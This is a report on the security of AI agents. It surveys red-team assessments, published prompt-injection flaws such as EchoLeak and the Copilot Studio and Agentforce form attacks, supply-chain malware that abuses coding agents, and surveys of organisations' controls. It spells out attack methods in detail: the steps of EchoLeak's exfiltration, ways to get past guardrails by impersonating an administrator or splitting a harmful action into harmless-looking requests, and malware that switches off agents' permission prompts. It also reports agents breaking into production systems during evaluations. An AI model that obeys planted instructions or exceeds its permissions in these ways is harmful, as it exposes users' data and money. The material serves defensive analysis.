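With a second-party agent, the retailer can often get part of CaMeL's protection without changing the harness. The retailer's payment system can require every refund to go back to the card that paid for the order. This prevents a customer's e-mail from redirecting the money, even though the payment system has no record of what the agent read. The rule works whether the agent runs on the retailer's servers or the supplier's.

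## Security tests of agents that organisations have built

Professional testers who attack working agents often find that the builders relied on a prompt or a text classifier instead of restricting the agent, and gave it more access than its users should have.

### Four recurring failures in NVIDIA's assessments

NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents*, published in July 2026, summarises six months of work by its AI Red Team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses. The agents ranged from simple coding tools to assistants that run all the time, and most took requests through a chat interface. When the team could exploit an agent, it typically found the same four failures. NVIDIA doesn't say how many of the agents were first-party, but the organisation that runs such an agent usually controls the settings that failed.

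The most common problem was a lack of access control on the agent itself. Several agents held the credentials of individual employees but answered anyone on the internal network. If the retailer's refund agent worked this way, a warehouse worker could open its chat window and issue refunds with a service manager's login. The testers could often also copy the credentials and use them outside the agent, where the harness's limits don't apply.

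The second failure was giving agents tools that run arbitrary code. Many harnesses include a command line because it can handle many jobs. Anyone who can influence the model's output, including by planting text that it reads, may then be able to run their own programs on the machine. Removing the command line doesn't always help, because an agent that can write files may change one that another program later runs.

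Many organisations also put no limits on outgoing traffic, so the testers could connect the agent's machine to their own and work on it directly. Where a network rule prevented this, they had to do everything through the conversation with the agent. This was slower and less reliable, because they had to get past output filters and start new sessions when the agent began to refuse. NVIDIA concludes that guardrails based on prompts or a second model close none of the four gaps. But its account suggests that filters and refusals do hinder attackers when a network rule blocks direct connections.

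The fourth failure was exposed secrets. The testers found passwords and access tokens in plain text in settings files, command histories and code repositories. Blocking network traffic didn't fully protect these secrets, because the agent could still read a password and reveal it in a chat reply.

The most common protection was a system prompt instructing the model to avoid risky behaviour, sometimes combined with a second model as judge. Testers reliably defeated it by claiming to be administrators or to be fixing a fault, by leading the agent towards a harmful action through a series of harmless-looking requests, or by asking for a routine task with a harmful side effect. For example, a judge model tends to approve installing a software package because coding agents do this all the time, but a malicious package can run its own code during installation.

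NVIDIA recommends access control on the agent first, then a sandbox, network traffic blocked by default, and storage that keeps secrets out of the agent's reach. It calls these controls highly effective when properly configured, but does not compare success rates with and without them. Its suggested sandboxes include Docker, virtual machines and its own product, OpenShell.

### The OWASP Top 10 and a test travel agent

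The Open Web Application Security Project (OWASP), a nonprofit whose standards software companies widely use, published a list of ten main risks for agents in December 2025. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) write in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* that hundreds of people contributed and that the entries respond to real incidents. They name an incident for six of the ten. The list gives people useful common terms for the risks, but it doesn't measure how often each one occurs.

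Milliman's *Securing AI agents* (2026) uses the list to report a test of an agent that the consulting firm built for the test. The agent helps users book holidays in Cornwall. A guardrail, written as a system prompt, checks whether each message is about travel. A supervising model then divides accepted requests into tasks for tools that look up the weather, search for hotels and handle bookings. DeepKeep, a company that sells security testing and protection for AI systems, attacked the agent with an automated program and longer conversations its researchers conducted by hand. It used only the agent's public interface and had no access to the code.

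DeepKeep reported nine findings. The table follows Milliman's matching of findings to OWASP risks.

| OWASP risk | What it means | Findings in the travel agent |
|---|---|---|
| Agent goal hijack | Typed or planted instructions change what the agent is trying to do | It confirmed a free hotel night after a fake system instruction and a story of hardship |
| Tool misuse and exploitation | The agent uses a legitimate tool in a harmful way | It inserted fake records, changed the structure of the database, repeated calls until an outside service cut it off, and gave a weather report it had just refused |
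| Identity and privilege abuse | Someone uses the agent's credentials or trusted position to gain access that nobody granted | None |
| Supply chain vulnerabilities | An outside tool or component is compromised | None |
| Unexpected code execution | Code that the agent writes or runs executes where it should not | It wrote Python and JavaScript on request |
| Memory and context poisoning | False stored or retrieved information affects later answers | It disclosed booking details of a supposed third party |
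| Insecure communication between agents | An attacker forges or alters agents' messages | None |
| Cascading failures | One fault spreads through several agents or tools | None |
| Human-agent trust exploitation | Misplaced trust or emotional pressure leads to an unsafe approval | It revealed its database query and internal calls; the free night also counts here |
| Rogue agents | An agent acts well outside its purpose | It invented a story about conflict between residents and tourists |

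The topic guardrail therefore failed in six of the ten categories. Milliman's summary overstates this result when it says that testers could bypass the guardrail across "virtually the entire" list. The four empty rows don't show that the agent was safe in those categories, because DeepKeep could not try some attacks through the public interface, such as replacing a supplier's component.

Some of the matches between failures and categories are also questionable, so the individual failures are better evidence than the number of categories. Disclosing another customer's booking looks more like identity and privilege abuse than memory poisoning, and an invented story is an ordinary model error. Milliman reports that the agent wrote code, but not that the code ran.

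The guardrail failed because it checked the topic of a message but not its purpose. It blocked a direct request for a recipe but allowed the same request when the user attached it to a hotel booking. The recipe is harmless, but a request to insert a fake booking is also about travel, so the same check could allow it. Similarly, a guardrail that checked only whether e-mails to the refund agent concerned an order would allow nearly every fraudulent claim.

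In another of Milliman's tests, a hotel owner added a false official notice to their own database entry, saying that the authorities had suspended the other hotels' licences. When a user later asked which hotels were available, the agent offered only that owner's hotel and repeated the claim about its competitors. No check on the user's question could have caught this false-fact attack, because the question was innocent.

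Milliman recommends guardrails at several positions:

- **Input:** a check for injected instructions and policy violations in the user's message.
- **Tool calls:** a list of approved tools, with limits on each call's arguments, scope and frequency.
- **Output:** a check for private data, passwords and internal details before the user receives the answer.
- **Monitoring:** a log of messages, tool calls and decisions, with continuous checks for unusual behaviour.

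The limits on tool calls would address several findings, including the repeated calls and the changes to the database. But as Milliman describes them, none of these checks examines the records that a tool returns, so the false hotel notice would still reach the model. A filter on retrieved material would check those records, though it would need a reliable list of licensed hotels to recognise the notice as false.

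Milliman tested DeepKeep's firewall on user input only. The firewall blocked 94% of attacks and 4% of legitimate requests, but Milliman doesn't give the number of either. DeepKeep both found the flaws and supplied the firewall.

### NCC Group's earlier findings

NCC Group had reported similar problems a year earlier. At the Black Hat security conference in August 2025, Brauchler described cases in which the firm's testers had run code in an internal cloud environment, obtained administrator passwords through an AI system's document search, and taken control of administrators' sessions.

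He explained the password case in an interview with CSO, a publication for security executives. The client had given its AI system access to the whole organisation's data without labelling how far each item could be trusted or setting permissions for the data and its users, so the system could not limit its retrieval to what the tester was entitled to see. A better filter on the tester's question might have blocked some requests for passwords, but the system would still have had access to the passwords.

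NCC Group traces most serious AI vulnerabilities to mistaken assumptions about how models interact with ordinary software. Brauchler suggests finding such mistakes without writing attack messages, by replacing the model with an attacker on the system diagram and listing everything the attacker could then do. An attacker in the refund agent's place could read every order the search tool returns and pay refunds up to the limit. The retailer could then ask which of these powers the agent needs when it reads customers' e-mails. The exercise doesn't depend on how an attack is worded, so it also covers messages that no one has thought of yet.

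NCC Group recommends designs similar to the separation of planner and reader, with tight limits on what the reader can pass on. According to the abstract of Brauchler's talk, these designs "completely mitigate" injection attacks. NCC Group's own example suggests that this is too strong, because a false product description can still make the reading model recommend buying the wrong quantity. NCC Group therefore wants the user to confirm the purchase.

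### The confused deputy problem

In the password case, the AI system had access that the tester lacked, and used it on the tester's behalf. This is the confused deputy problem. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes it through an incident at Tymshare, a company that rented out computing time. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run, had permission to write to a system directory. Users could name a file where the compiler would put debugging information. One user named the company's billing file, which was in that directory, and the compiler overwrote it. The user had no right to change the file, but the compiler did, and it didn't check whose rights should apply.

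*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) identifies three complications for AI agents: an agent's decisions depend on its prompt and on chance, authority passes through several people and programs, and a hostile request may arrive inside a document. In its example, a user asks an agent only to summarise invoices, but a message in the inbox requests a payment. The agent passes the request to a finance agent but doesn't pass on the restriction to read-only work. The payment service then receives a valid credential and pays, because it cannot detect that the user never authorised a payment. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds that developers generally don't train models to question the authority of whoever instructs them.

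The problem also arises when nobody is trying to trick the agent. Suppose the retailer's staff can ask the refund agent about customers, and the agent can read every record. A fraud investigator and a warehouse worker both ask for the fraud notes on the same account. Only the investigator may see them, but the questions and the notes are identical, so a text guardrail can't tell the two cases apart, just as it couldn't tell a manager's refund instruction from a customer's.

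*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) represents such permissions as a list of pairs. In this example, the list would contain (investigator, fraud notes) but not (warehouse worker, fraud notes). The framework also requires that the agent pursue an authorised task, that each action serve that task, and that the agent's instructions come from an authenticated source. Software can often only estimate whether an agent meets those requirements, because it has to infer which text caused an action. Checking a pair against a list is exact, and ordinary databases already do it if the harness tells them which employee is asking.

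A retailer could instead put the access rules in the guardrail's prompt, but models apply such rules unreliably. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (2025) compared prompting, separate verification steps and additional training as ways to make models follow database access rules. Models still allowed some forbidden requests and refused some permitted ones. Newer models may make fewer mistakes, but the retailer gains little by using a model to enforce rules that its database can enforce exactly.

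Software for building agents may not check whether each action is authorised. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) examined the public code of the LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and Stripe Agent toolkits. All three can limit which tools an agent has. By default, none checks whether the specific values in a call, such as the account that will receive a payment, are authorised before the call runs. In a demonstration with a simulated shop, LangChain's standard code carried out a call that redirected the shop's payouts to an attacker's account.

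Mellafe Zuvic's own control, ScopeGate, blocked that call by comparing the account number with a list that the model cannot change. It also blocked all 29 unauthorised attempts by an attacking model that received the reason for each refusal. An earlier version accepted a special value meaning "not a number" as a payment amount, so fixed rules need testing too. ScopeGate's published rules don't check which employee made the request, so they would stop a refund to a stranger's account but not the warehouse worker's request for fraud notes.

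Brauchler recommends sending every operation through the user's own session, so that the database applies that person's permissions. NVIDIA also advises matching an agent's permissions to those of the user who invokes it. This prevents the agent from fetching the fraud notes when it is working for the warehouse worker. Like AWS's similar rule, it doesn't help when hidden instructions reach an agent working for a manager who is allowed to see all the notes. A refund agent that starts whenever an e-mail arrives has no employee's session to use, so the retailer has to give it narrow permissions of its own.

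### Selected samples and missing figures

Tests of complete systems find problems that benchmarks with simulated tools miss, such as a password in a command history. One successful break-in proves that a particular system had a weakness, but it is little evidence of how common the weakness is. The ways the testers chose their systems also make this hard to estimate.

NVIDIA doesn't say how many agents it tested or what share resisted, and its four failures describe the agents it exploited. Brauchler told CSO that almost every AI system NCC Group had assessed was vulnerable. That covers dozens of applications, but organisations that commission a security test may differ from those that don't. Milliman built its travel agent to demonstrate vulnerabilities, so it illustrates a common design but isn't evidence about companies' actual agents.

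Outsiders also can't check many of the results. Brauchler hid most of the exposed passwords in his presentation to protect the client, and Milliman's public paper omits the detailed records in DeepKeep's full report. Without those details, readers can't tell whether a guardrail failed because of its design or a bad configuration. The accounts leave out how many attacks the guardrails stopped before one succeeded.

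NVIDIA and the security company Lakera were more open in an earlier project, *A Safety and Security Framework* (2025). They tested NVIDIA's AI-Q Research Assistant and released more than 10,000 records of attack and defence runs, according to Help Net Security's *NVIDIA research shows how agentic AI fails under attack*. Other researchers can examine those records, but they all come from a single agent, which NVIDIA built.

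Commercial interests affect the recommendations more than the basic finding. DeepKeep sells guardrails, and Milliman concludes that agents need better ones in more places. NCC Group sells security testing and advice, and Brauchler wants organisations to redesign their applications. Both still agree with NVIDIA that a prompt or a single text filter is not enough.

A retailer that commissions its own test can ask for the information these accounts lack. The testers should record every attempt, including those a guardrail blocked, and repeat the successful attacks with each control switched on and off. They should also log in as employees with different permissions and ask the agent for the same records. If a tester logged in as the warehouse worker receives the fraud notes, the retailer needs to correct the agent's database access before it adjusts the guardrail.

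## Incidents, field measurements and surveys

Researchers have disclosed many flaws in deployed AI agents before any known abuse, but there are far fewer confirmed attacks. Most of those spread through ordinary software, such as a malicious package, so a guardrail that reads messages had little chance of stopping them. Google has searched the web for planted instructions, and surveys have asked organisations about their controls, but neither the search nor the surveys measured how often attacks succeed.

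### Confirmed attacks and disclosed flaws

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) sorts the evidence by what it establishes. A laboratory demonstration proves that an attack can work, and a flaw in a real product shows that customers may have been at risk. Only a real break-in or malicious software in actual use counts as a confirmed incident.

Severity scores rate the damage an attack could do, whether or not it has harmed anyone. Microsoft gave EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, 9.3 out of 10, and the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, although Microsoft knew of no customer who had been harmed by it.

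| Case | Kind of application | What is known about abuse |
|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak (2025) | Supplier's assistant with access to company data | Researchers demonstrated it; no known abuse |
| Form flaws in Copilot Studio and Agentforce (2026) | Second-party agents | Researchers demonstrated them; the suppliers patched both |
| ServiceNow flaw (repaired 2025, announced 2026) | Second-party agents | A researcher found it; no evidence of abuse |
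| Mini Shai-Hulud (May 2026) | Coding agents on developers' computers | Confirmed attack |
| Lilli (February 2026) | First-party assistant | Reported break-in, by either a tester or an attacker |

### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their mailboxes, files and chats. Microsoft builds and runs it, and it can read whatever the employee asking can read. It is therefore more like a public chatbot with a mailbox connector than an agent the customer has configured.

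In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that an outsider could steal some of this material by sending one e-mail. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) describes the attack.

1. The attacker e-mails an employee. The message contains instructions that seem to be for the employee and never mentions AI, so Microsoft's injection classifier lets it through.
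2. The employee later asks Copilot about a routine subject, such as leave of absence. The e-mail covers many such subjects, which makes Copilot likely to retrieve it along with internal documents.
3. Copilot follows the instructions and adds an image to its answer. The image's web address contains the most sensitive information in Copilot's context. Microsoft's filter removes ordinary external links but misses a less common way of writing them.
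4. The employee's browser tries to load the image. A fixed rule blocks unknown sites but allows a Microsoft Teams service that will fetch any address it receives, and this service delivers the data to the attacker.

The employee didn't have to click anything. The e-mail also included a request not to mention it, so Copilot's answer didn't reveal where the instructions came from.

EchoLeak got past Microsoft's injection classifier, link filter and fixed network rule. Like the lists of approved sites at Anthropic and Salesforce, the network rule failed because it permitted an address that could carry data to an outsider. The attack is therefore evidence against badly written fixed rules as well as against classifiers.

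Only Microsoft could repair the service. It did so on its own servers in May 2025, about a month before Aim published the details, and customers didn't have to install anything. Ravia wrote that, to Aim's knowledge, no administrator's setting could have prevented the attack. But according to Aim Security's Q&A page, *EchoLeak*, organisations can configure Copilot to ignore external e-mail. Microsoft may have added that setting afterwards, as Reddy and Gujral (2025), in a case study also titled *EchoLeak* and based on public material, mention reports that the patches introduced options to restrict Copilot's use of external communications.

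Reddy and Gujral compared possible controls without running experiments. They expect that a stricter list of sites the browser may contact would stop the theft even after the e-mail has misled Copilot. They do not expect labels around outside text to be enough by themselves.

The paper is inconsistent about a rule that keeps external e-mail out of answers about internal projects. According to its text, the rule would stop EchoLeak, but its comparison table marks the rule as ineffective against the final theft. The text is more convincing, because Copilot can't follow instructions in an e-mail it never reads. A refund agent can't use this protection because its job is to read customers' e-mails, so the retailer has to restrict where the agent can send data.

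The repair closed one route, but researchers found another within about a year. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (June 2026) described a critical flaw in Copilot's enterprise search that could expose e-mails, private files and login codes after a single click. The attack combined instructions inserted through a link with two conventional web flaws.

### Forms and e-mails that reach second-party agents

An outsider can also reach an agent that a company has built on a supplier's platform. In July 2025, Zenity published a test of its replica of a Copilot Studio agent built by the consulting firm McKinsey. It did not test McKinsey's own agent. Zenity e-mailed planted instructions to the replica, which replied with customer data from Salesforce. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection* (2025) calls the report sobering, although its author is generally suspicious of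 security researchers' claims.

Microsoft rated the flaw critical and released a fix within two months. Zenity wrote for the Cloud Security Alliance that its tests indicated the fix was mainly an injection classifier. The classifier blocked the original message, but Zenity doubted that it made other Copilot Studio agents safe.

Security Boulevard's *Microsoft and Salesforce Patch AI Agent Flaws That Could Leak Sensitive Data* (2026) describes an attack in which an outsider typed instructions into a SharePoint form connected to a Copilot agent, and the agent e-mailed customer data to the attacker. According to Adversa AI's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Agent Security Risks*, a vendor's assessment, the platform's defences detected the attack but didn't block it. An alert alone is little help when the agent can send the data seconds later.

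Salesforce's Agentforce platform had a similar flaw. Companies collect enquiries from possible customers through a form that anyone can fill in without logging in. Researchers put instructions in the form, and an agent that processed the enquiry treated the instructions as trusted and e-mailed out records of other possible customers.

Microsoft and Salesforce repaired their platforms, but organisations that use them also control part of this risk. If the retailer's refund agent could send e-mail only to the address on the order it is processing, planted text could not redirect a reply to a stranger. The retailer could enforce this limit in its own mail system if the supplier's product doesn't offer it. The agent might still send one customer's details to another, so the retailer also needs to reduce the number of records it can access.

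### The ServiceNow login flaw

Aaron Costello, a researcher at the security company AppOmni, found a flaw in ServiceNow's agent platform. According to AppOmni, the platform used the same built-in secret key for every customer and matched incoming requests to employees' accounts by e-mail address alone. Someone with the key and an employee's address could therefore pose as that employee, bypass the usual login checks and start the agent's workflows without using any deceptive text.

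AppOmni calls this the most severe AI-driven vulnerability found so far. The flaw was a conventional login failure, but the agent made it worse by letting an impostor do more. If the retailer's refund agent ran on a platform with this flaw, an outsider could pose as the service manager and ask for a refund in normal words.

The published accounts don't mention a guardrail. The request appeared to come from someone with authority, so a guardrail that checked only the request would have had no basis for blocking it. Proper authentication would have stopped the attack, and narrower permissions for the agent would have limited the damage.

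On 30 October 2025, ServiceNow updated most of the instances it hosts, according to The Hacker News (2026). It also gave patches to partners and self-hosting customers. Those customers had to install the patch, so some may have remained exposed for longer. The Hacker News found no evidence of abuse, and GCVE, a public database, lists the vulnerability's exploitation status as "none".

### Malicious software that uses coding agents

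Of the confirmed 2026 attacks that Matsuoka reviews, Mini Shai-Hulud comes closest to an attack on deployed agents. In May, attackers compromised about 323 packages on npm, a public registry of JavaScript software. Installing one also ran a program that collected credentials.

The program then changed the start-up settings of Claude Code and of a popular code editor so that it ran again whenever the developer opened a session or a project folder. It also searched the computer for other projects and copied the same settings into them.

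The settings ran before the developer had typed anything and without the model choosing to run them, so a guardrail on messages or proposed tool calls would not have checked them. To repair an affected computer, developers had to find and remove the altered settings as well as the package. Clearing the agent's conversation history or changing its model would not have helped.

Installing packages in a sandbox without credentials could have prevented the first theft. Write-protecting the settings files would have stopped the program from using them to return. The organisation that manages the developer's computer is responsible for both controls, while the registry and the package's maintainers have to remove the malicious versions.

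In an earlier attack, in August 2025, malicious versions of Nx, a software development tool, searched victims' computers for coding agents from Anthropic, Google and Amazon. They tried to start the agents with options that skip permission requests and have them look for sensitive files. The agents were unmodified products, and human approval gave no protection because the malware turned it off. Any operating-system limits on the agents' file access would still have applied.

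In July 2025, an attacker used an access token with excessive permissions to tamper with an official release of the extension for Amazon Q, AWS's coding assistant. The attacker added an instruction for the agent to delete local files and cloud resources. AWS determined that a syntax error had prevented the code from running. The company revoked the token and released a clean version, which users then had to install.

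The Amazon Q case is closer to the poisoned tools and skills in the laboratory tests, since the payload was an instruction for a model, but it reached users through a compromised release process. A narrower token could have kept the payload out, and an agent without permission to delete cloud resources could not have followed the instruction to delete them. Matsuoka also counts hostile skills in public registries as confirmed. Their presence shows that people distribute them, but not how many organisations have suffered losses.

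### The breach of McKinsey's Lilli

Milliman reports that an autonomous AI agent broke into Lilli, McKinsey's internal AI platform, in February 2026. In under two hours it obtained 46.5 million chat messages, 95 system prompts and the credentials of 57,000 users. Milliman takes the account from CodeWall and doesn't state whether CodeWall was testing the platform or attacking it, so the case is good evidence of a serious weakness but not clearly of a crime.

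The agent got in through SQL injection, which parameterised queries prevent. The platform had 22 endpoints (addresses where programs can send it requests) that required no login.

Milliman groups this breach with two incidents involving customer chatbots and says all three have the same underlying cause, that building an agent has become easier than securing one. That is true, but Milliman also says that attacks on agents arrive as ordinary language, which doesn't describe SQL injection. Milliman doesn't mention any guardrail on Lilli, but one on employees' conversations would not have helped, because the SQL commands went to the database without passing through the model.

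McKinsey ran the platform, so it could add the missing logins and correct the queries, but it also had to find such faults itself. A retailer that spends its whole security budget on testing its refund agent against hostile e-mails could leave the agent's order history open in the same way.

Conversation logs also need protection, because a complete record of what the refund agent read and did contains customers' addresses and complaints. Anyone who steals the record gets much of the data that the agent's narrow permissions were meant to protect.

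### Google's search of public web pages

For *AI threats in the wild* (April 2026), Google's security researchers looked for instructions that people had planted on public websites for AI systems to read. They used Common Crawl, an archive whose monthly snapshots each contain two to three billion pages.

The researchers first searched for common injection phrases. Most matches were harmless, often because the page was a research paper or article about prompt injection. They then used Google's Gemini model to classify each text's purpose and judge whether it belonged on the page. Finally, people reviewed the results.

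Many of the remaining instructions were pranks, such as telling an AI assistant to change its tone. Some website owners wanted assistants to add useful context to summaries, and others wanted them to recommend a particular business. One site tried to keep AI systems away by sending them to a page that never finished loading, which is a simple version of the attacks that waste an agent's computation.

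Google classified instructions as malicious if they aimed to steal data or destroy files. It found only a few attempts to steal data, and many of the malicious texts looked like experiments by individual website owners. They didn't use the more advanced methods that security researchers had published.

Between November 2025 and February 2026, the malicious category grew by 32%. Google gives no absolute counts, so the increase is hard to interpret. A 32% rise from 25 pages to 33 could easily be chance, but one from 2,500 to 3,300 would be a clear change. At that rate the number would roughly triple in a year, but two dates are too few to establish a trend.

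The count also measures attempts, not successful attacks. Google didn't test whether the instructions worked, and a page in an archive may never have reached an agent with permissions an attacker could use. One working message like EchoLeak's would do more harm than many copies of an instruction that every current model ignores.

The search probably also missed some attacks. It began with known phrases, so it could overlook instructions written as if for a person, which is how EchoLeak's e-mail got past Microsoft's classifier. Common Crawl leaves out most social media and pages behind a login, and it contains no private e-mail, the refund agent's main source of outside text.

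Forcepoint, a security vendor, published examples of planted instructions in the same week. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* presents both Forcepoint's and Google's reports as evidence of real attacks. The reports establish that people are planting instructions, but Google describes mostly simple experiments and pranks, which is more cautious than the headline. Google expects the attempts to become more numerous and sophisticated as agents become more valuable targets and attackers automate their work.

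### Surveys of visibility and controls

A web archive can't show what happens inside organisations, so the main evidence of that comes from surveys. In March 2026, the consortium behind AIUC-1, a security framework for AI agents, published a briefing with input from a Stanford research lab and more than 40 security executives. Help Net Security's *AI went from assistant to autonomous actor and security never caught up* reports these figures from the briefing.

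| Share | What they reported | What the figure leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 80% of organisations | Risky agent behaviour, including unauthorised access and improper exposure of data | How often it happened, and whether an attacker caused it |
| 21% of executives | Complete visibility into agents' permissions, tool use or data access | How much the other 79% could see |
| 86% of organisations | No visibility into their AI data flows | Whether those flows involved agents |
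| 64% of companies with turnover above $1 billion | Losses of more than $1 million from AI failures | How much came from attacks, and how much from agents |
| One in five organisations | A breach linked to unauthorised AI use | Whether the breach involved an agent |
| 63% of employees who used AI tools | Pasting sensitive company data into personal chatbot accounts | Whether anyone misused the data |

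Help Net Security attributes the 64% figure to a survey by the consulting firm EY but doesn't name the surveys behind the other five figures. It gives no sample sizes, exact questions or sponsors for any of the six, so the percentages are weak evidence about organisations in general. A survey of a monitoring company's customers, for example, could give very different results from a random sample.

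The two visibility figures probably come from different groups or surveys, so a reader can't combine them. The 21% with complete visibility into agents and the 86% with no visibility into AI data flows add up to 107%. If one group had answered both questions, at least 7% of it would have claimed both.

The 21% figure also depends on the survey's wording. An executive who knows the permissions of nine agents out of ten doesn't have complete visibility and would fall outside the 21%. The other 79% may therefore include both well-run security teams and companies that have no idea how many agents they use.

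The 80% figure counts organisations, not agents, so a retailer can't use it to estimate how often its own refund agent will go wrong. If each agent independently had a 2% chance of doing something risky in a year, an organisation with 80 agents would have about an 80% chance of at least one such event (1 − 0.98^80). The figure could also be 80% if four in five companies each had a single agent that misbehaved every day.

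Several contributors to the briefing also have a commercial interest in stronger controls. Sanmi Koyejo, who leads the Stanford lab, co-founded Virtue AI, which has published a case study on applying AI security controls at a financial firm. Help Net Security also quotes an executive at 1Password, which sells software for managing credentials. Their recommendations may still be right, and many match those of NVIDIA's testers and AWS.

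Koyejo acknowledges that nobody has yet run large, long-term studies comparing incident rates under specific technical controls with those under broader governance frameworks. He reports that early adopters of technical standards get through procurement faster and are better prepared for audits, but these benefits don't show that fewer attacks succeed.

He also cites tests in which attackers used fine-tuning to bypass the built-in safeguards of Claude Haiku in 72% of cases and GPT-4o in 57%. A customer who e-mails the refund agent can't fine-tune its model, so these rates don't apply to that threat.

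### Why there have been few public catastrophes

A writer at the security company Sophos argues in SC Media that indirect injection against business agents is still mostly a theoretical threat, because the best-known examples are demonstrations. He adds that no widely understood, enterprise-scale catastrophe has yet forced company boards to pay attention. The absence of such a catastrophe could reflect low risk, limited deployment or poor detection.

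Limited deployment was a good explanation in 2025, because an attacker gains little from hijacking an agent that can only summarise test documents. Aim's co-founder Adir Gruss told Fortune (2025) that most organisations were "just experimenting" with agents and were afraid to go further.

It has become less convincing since then. According to the AIUC-1 briefing, companies have moved from pilot projects to agents that handle customer data and carry out transactions. Reddy and Gujral note that more than 10,000 businesses were already using Microsoft 365 Copilot in mid-2024. Potential targets existed by then, although an assistant that answers questions gives attackers fewer opportunities than an agent that pays refunds.

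The risk may also have been low because attackers had easier options. Google says attackers weigh effort against reward, and that injection used to be difficult and unreliable. Mini Shai-Hulud and the Nx attack stole credentials with ordinary code, which doesn't depend on how a model interprets a sentence. Researchers also helped by reporting EchoLeak and the platform flaws to suppliers, who fixed them before any known abuse, but this protection lasts only as long as researchers find such flaws before attackers do.

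Poor detection is harder to rule out. EchoLeak's instructions hid their source from the employee. In ShadowLeak, a similar attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research feature in 2025, OpenAI's servers sent the stolen data. Matsuoka notes that the theft could therefore be missing from the victim company's browser and device records. Victims might never have known if criminals had used the flaw, which researchers exploited successfully in every repeated test before OpenAI fixed it.

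A simple calculation shows how much detection matters. Suppose 10,000 retailers run refund agents, a share r of them suffer a successful injection in a year, and victims detect and publish a share d of these cases. If the cases are independent, the chance that nobody publishes one is

(1 − r × d)^10,000

With no published cases, r × d is probably below about 0.03%, since a higher value would produce at least one report more than 95% of the time. If victims published every case, fewer than about three of the 10,000 retailers would have been attacked. If they published only one case in a hundred, as many as 300 could have been attacked without any public report.

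Small losses are especially likely to stay hidden. A retailer that pays an undeserved $80 refund may record it as normal customer fraud, even if planted instructions caused the payment. Companies generally have no reason to publish such losses, whereas researchers and security vendors gain attention by publishing flaws. Public records therefore probably overstate the importance of unusual technical attacks compared with routine dishonesty.

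Agents have also caused serious incidents without prompt injection. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber-security evaluation. In separate evaluations, an Anthropic model published a software package that ran on 15 real systems. Matsuoka treats these as confirmed incidents but not as prompt injection, because the evaluators had told the agents to attack and had failed to isolate them. The cases show that an agent with enough access can do real damage, but not how often outsiders take control of agents that businesses use.

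The available evidence suggests that large, visible thefts through injected instructions are rare. If they were frequent, many victims would probably notice them and some would become public. Small or unnoticed thefts could be much more common, and neither Google's count nor the surveys can rule that out.

The retailer could learn more from its own refunds by picking 300 completed ones at random and checking each against photographs, returned goods and the agent's log. If it found no manipulated refunds, the true share would probably be below about 1%. With 100,000 refunds a year at $80 each, losses could still reach $80,000 a year, so the retailer might check a larger sample.
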